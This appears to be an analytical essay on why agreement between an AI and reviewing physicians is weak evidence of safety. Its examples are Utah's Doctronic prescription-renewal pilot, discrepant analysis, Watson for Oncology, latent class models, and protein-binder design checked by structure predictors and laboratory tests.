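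The matching treatment plans are weak evidence that the AI had understood the patients' conditions. The plans matched in 496 cases and the diagnoses in only 405, so the plans must have matched in at least 91 of the 95 cases with different diagnoses. Either many urgent-care complaints need similar treatment whatever the exact diagnosis, or the study had a loose standard for a match.

Doctronic does not say in its application whether the clinicians knew the AI's diagnosis. On the company's ordinary service, patients talk to the AI before they can choose a video visit, so some may have repeated its suggestion to the clinician. The study also compared opinions without following the patients to find out which diagnosis was right.

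Moreover, the study tested diagnosis, not prescription renewals. An AI that can diagnose a sore throat may still fail to notice that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results nevertheless convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

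### Five months of physician review

Utah published its first data on renewals in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI proposed a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these proposals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

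These percentages imply the following counts for every 100 requests:

| | Physician found renewal appropriate | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| **AI proposed renewal** | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| **AI escalated** | 8.7 | 19.3 |

The physicians found renewal appropriate in about 74 of 100 requests. If their judgements did not depend on the AI's, they would have agreed with 74% of the proposals from a system that always proposed renewal, so 74% is the baseline for the 91% figure. The AI and the physicians agreed on about 85% of all requests, a kappa of about 0.61 after correcting for chance agreement, so the AI was doing more than proposing renewal every time.

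However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also knew the AI's answer, since they were reviewing its recommendation, and seeing an answer can sway even experienced reviewers, as the mammography experiment showed. The sample was also small. If the data covered 250 requests, sampling error alone would make the observed 91% consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 87% to 95%.

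A more serious problem is that the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. A 6 May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists what a pharmacy record lacks compared with a full health record, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and recent pregnancies. If a patient who takes metformin for diabetes has developed kidney disease and does not know to mention it, the AI could propose a renewal and the physician could agree because nothing in the file looks wrong. Other physicians reviewing the same file would probably agree too.

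The memo acknowledges that full records matter most for long-term conditions, the pilot's main subject. It also says that nobody can yet describe the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because patients who chose the service may differ from other patients. It recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or speak to a clinician.

Neither the 91% nor the 69% measures what happened to patients. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It added that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases. The absence of reported incidents in a small pilot can't rule out uncommon harms. If 250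 patients used the service and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The state also relies on someone recognising and reporting a harm.

### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

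The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They invited the board to check how often the AI and physicians agreed as the data came in.

The May memo makes a broader case. Clinicians often approve renewals for a colleague's patients with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can extend some prescriptions from the dispensing record alone. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. If easier renewals prevented some of these deaths, a system that made occasional mistakes could still do more good than harm. This is a reasonable argument for a pilot, but agreement rates are not enough to test it. Testing it would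 require comparing outcomes for patients who use the service with outcomes for similar patients who do not.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board on 25 June that agreement with reviewers does not establish safety on its own. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses important problems, causes medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It urged the board, until such evidence existed, to oppose renewals without a physician's prior approval.

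Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticised the inclusion of certain drugs in the pilot. After consulting clinical experts, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before any renewal of a blood thinner. This was one of the pilot's most specific safety changes, and it did not come from the agreement data. A physician who reviews one request at a time may not ask whether the drug should be on the list.

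Outside evidence may come later. In March, the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started such an evaluation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. In July, Doctronic said it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year.

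Nolla Health, which began a Utah pilot for acne prescriptions in September, also states that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The system chooses from a fixed set of approved treatments, and the pilot offers only creams and gels for non-severe acne. With so few options, a clinician and an AI would often agree even if neither had looked closely at the case.

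### Re-examining only the disagreements

The state's data sheet also gives a higher figure, 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed a case when the first asked for more information before a renewal.

Such a figure can be misleading. For example, an AI and a physician might agree on 91 of 100 cases. A second physician reviews the other nine and sides with the AI in six, so the AI appears to be right in 97 cases. But nobody has re-examined the 91 agreed cases. If the AI and the first physician were both wrong in five of them, the AI was right in 86 of the agreed cases and six of the disputed ones, for a true accuracy of 92%.

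Rechecking only the cases where the AI and the first reviewer disagree can raise the AI's score but never lower it. Those cases start as failures and may be changed to successes, while the cases where the two agree still count as successes even if both are wrong. The bias is worst when the AI and the first reviewer make the same errors, because the recheck misses all of them.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the 97% figure is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians approved. It is not an estimate of how often the AI was right. Counting approval by either physician also makes the test easier to pass. If each physician independently approved half of the unsafe renewals, at least one would approve 75% of them.

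According to the slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but the slides give no figures. If the second reviews covered only disputed cases, they could not establish this, because the second physician usually disagreed with the first on those cases and the rest would have no second opinion.

Two other parts of the evidence have the same gap. In the 500-case study, experts reviewed only the cases with different diagnoses. They preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of these and the clinician's in 9.3%, and considered the rest equivalent. This suggests that the AI's diagnoses were often at least as good as the clinicians' when they differed, but the experts could not find mistakes that both had made. Doctronic's risk ratings for the renewals ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", but they also covered only disagreements. A more dangerous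 renewal could have gone unrated if both the AI and the physician approved it.

Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis. Alula Hadgu criticised it in *The Lancet* in 1996, when researchers were using it to evaluate new tests for chlamydia. They ran a further test when a new test found an infection that the older laboratory culture had missed, but not when the two agreed. In 2007 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration advised makers of diagnostic tests against revising their results in this way.

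The remedy is to re-examine a random sample of the agreed cases too. In the example, a reviewer might check 30 of the 91 agreed cases and find two errors. That would suggest about six errors among all 91 and put the AI's accuracy at about 91%. The reviewer should not know which cases were disputed or what the AI answered. The reviewer also needs information that the first physician did not have, such as the full health record.

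### Watson for Oncology

In an earlier case, agreement served as evidence of the quality of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, compared its advice with the decisions of a Bengaluru hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together. They reported 93% agreement across 638 breast cancer cases.

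The first comparison found agreement of only 73%. Some of the board's decisions were up to two years older than Watson's advice, and treatments had changed since. The board therefore reconsidered the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's advice, and agreement rose to 93%. Hiding the advice was good practice, and updating old decisions was reasonable. But the board did not reconsider the cases in which it had agreed with Watson, and new treatments could have changed those decisions too.

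The definition of agreement was also generous. Watson sorted treatments into those it recommended, those it offered for consideration and those it advised against. The board's choice counted as a match if it was in either of the first two groups.

Critics replied that none of this showed any benefit to patients. In a 2017 investigation for the health news site STAT, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported that IBM had published no studies of how the system affected patients. They also reported that a Danish hospital had dropped Watson after its doctors agreed with the system in only about a third of cases. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained Watson, so its agreement with other doctors partly measured how closely those doctors followed that hospital's preferences. The agreement rate alone did not show whether Watson was right, because doctors might have agreed with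 it out of habits they shared with its trainers, or disagreed because local practice differed for good reasons.

Even if such a system always agreed with the specialists, it couldn't improve their decisions. It might still save time or help doctors who have no specialists nearby, but a study would have to measure those benefits directly.

### When the reference standard makes mistakes

In all these cases, the clinicians' judgement is the reference standard, and it contains errors of its own. Suppose that physicians judge 95 of 100 renewals correctly and that the AI agrees with them on 91. The AI's accuracy then depends on where the physicians' five errors fall:

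- If all five are among the agreed cases, the AI made the same five errors. It was right in the other 86 agreed cases and in none of the disputed ones, for an accuracy of 86%.
- If all five are among the disputed cases, the AI was right in those five as well as in the 91 agreed ones, for an accuracy of 96%.
- If the AI and the physicians err independently, the AI's accuracy is about 95.6%.

An imperfect standard can therefore make an AI look better or worse than it is. When the AI and the physicians err independently, many of the physicians' mistakes are counted as the AI's, so its accuracy is higher than the agreement rate, but when they make the same errors, those are counted as correct answers. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

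Medical researchers can deal with this by convening a panel of experts, combining several tests into one standard, or following patients until the disease becomes apparent. For example, if two radiologists consider a scan clear and the patient develops a tumour six months later, the tumour casts doubt on their reading. When no such standard exists, researchers sometimes use latent class models, which treat the truth as unobserved and estimate it from the pattern of results. The Dawid-Skene method for combining verifiers belongs to the same family.

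In a well-known version from 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter applied two tests to two populations with different rates of a disease. Each test can be positive or negative, so each population has four possible pairs of results. Their shares must add up to 100%, which leaves three independent figures per population, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: how often each test detects the disease and how often it gives a false alarm, and how common the disease is in each population. With as many equations as unknowns, the researchers can estimate the accuracy of both tests without knowing who is ill.

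The method assumes that the two tests err independently given the patient's true condition, that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and that the disease is more common in one population than the other. An AI and a physician could serve as the two tests, and renewal requests from two clinics as the two populations. But a physician who reads the AI's file and sees its recommendation will not err independently of the AI. The method would then usually count many of their shared errors as correct answers and overestimate the accuracy of both.

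Statisticians can add a term for shared errors, but they may not be able to estimate its size from the data. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed in 2004 that, with only a few tests, models that make different assumptions about shared errors can fit the results almost equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. The most useful addition is therefore some cases with a trustworthy answer from another source, such as a full medical record or the patient's later health.

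### Structure predictors and laboratory tests

Protein designers can obtain such an answer within weeks. A common goal is a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. The usual process has five steps:

1. A design program proposes a shape that should fit against the target.
2. A second program chooses a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
3. A structure predictor, such as AlphaFold, predicts from the sequence how the protein will fold and where it will sit on the target.
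4. The designers keep the proteins for which the prediction matches the intended structure and the predictor is confident about it.
5. A laboratory makes these proteins and measures whether they stick to the target.

The predictor is the verifier in this process. In the simplest version, it works from the sequences without being given the intended structure, so a match resembles two people reaching the same answer separately. In a popular variant, AlphaFold starts from the designed structure as an initial guess, which makes the prediction easier but makes a match more like one person accepting an answer they were shown.

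Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues reported in 2023 that deep learning methods, including the use of AlphaFold to filter designs, raised the success rate of binder design nearly tenfold. The earlier rate was so low that most designs still failed.

The largest comparison of scores with laboratory results is *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath, Rygaard and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 3,766 designed binders for 15 targets. Only 11.6% bound. The researchers reran all the designs through several structure predictors and compared more than 200 measurements of each design with its laboratory result.

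The best single measurement was ipSAE, a score from AlphaFold 3 that measures the predictor's confidence in the relative position of the two proteins where they touch. Overath and colleagues used the lower of the score's two values for each pair of proteins. Its average precision, which is high when the top-ranked designs are mostly real binders, was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a measure designers commonly used. Simple models that combined a few measurements did best. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which designs to test first, but a high score is far from proof that a protein will bind.

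Designers seldom make proteins that the predictor rejects, so laboratory results also tell them much more about false acceptance than about false rejection. The selection in Utah was different, because second reviews there covered only the disagreements. A laboratory could estimate how many good designs it was discarding by making and testing a random sample of the rejected ones. Because most of the tested designs had already passed some filter, the meta-analysis may also understate how well the scores would separate good designs from bad ones in an unfiltered set.

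Designers can also over-optimise a protein for a predictor's score, just as a model can be over-optimised for a grader's. BindCraft, a design program from 2025, adjusts a protein until AlphaFold predicts with high confidence that it will bind. To reduce the risk that the protein scores well only because of AlphaFold's errors, BindCraft then has another program redesign much of the sequence and checks the result with a version of AlphaFold that was not used in the first step. The two versions are closely related, so they may share some errors. Between 10% and 100% of the designs bound in the laboratory, depending on the target, and only the experiments could show which targets were difficult.

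### Acting on an opinion or on an experiment

A 12% success rate can be adequate for protein design, though it would be unacceptable for prescriptions. If each design has an 11.6% chance of binding and the results are independent, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 92% chance of finding at least one binder. Testing the failures takes time and money, but nobody goes on to use them. The predictor only has to make the search affordable, because the laboratory uses the experimental results to choose which proteins go forward.

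In Utah, no experiment follows the physician's approval. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician, but this only adds another opinion before the patient takes the drug. In the pilot's third phase, physicians will routinely review only 5% to 10% of renewals, and only afterward. If physicians would still question 9% of the AI's proposals, most of those would go through without a physician's review unless a pharmacist or patient asked for one. Many might be harmless, since the second physician usually sided with the AI, but the agreement data can't show how many.

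Laboratory tests have limits too. A protein may stick to the equipment instead of the target, or bind too weakly for the test to detect. A protein that binds in a dish may also do nothing useful in a patient. But these errors have different causes from the predictor's errors, so a design that passes both checks has two largely separate pieces of evidence in its favour.

Researchers can run experiments in medicine too, but these are slower and need many more participants. Utah could randomly assign willing patients to the AI service or to ordinary renewals, then compare missed doses, side effects and hospital admissions. If ordinary renewals led to serious harm in 1% of patients, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% with the AI service. The first two phases of the pilot cover 1,250 patients in total and have no comparison group.
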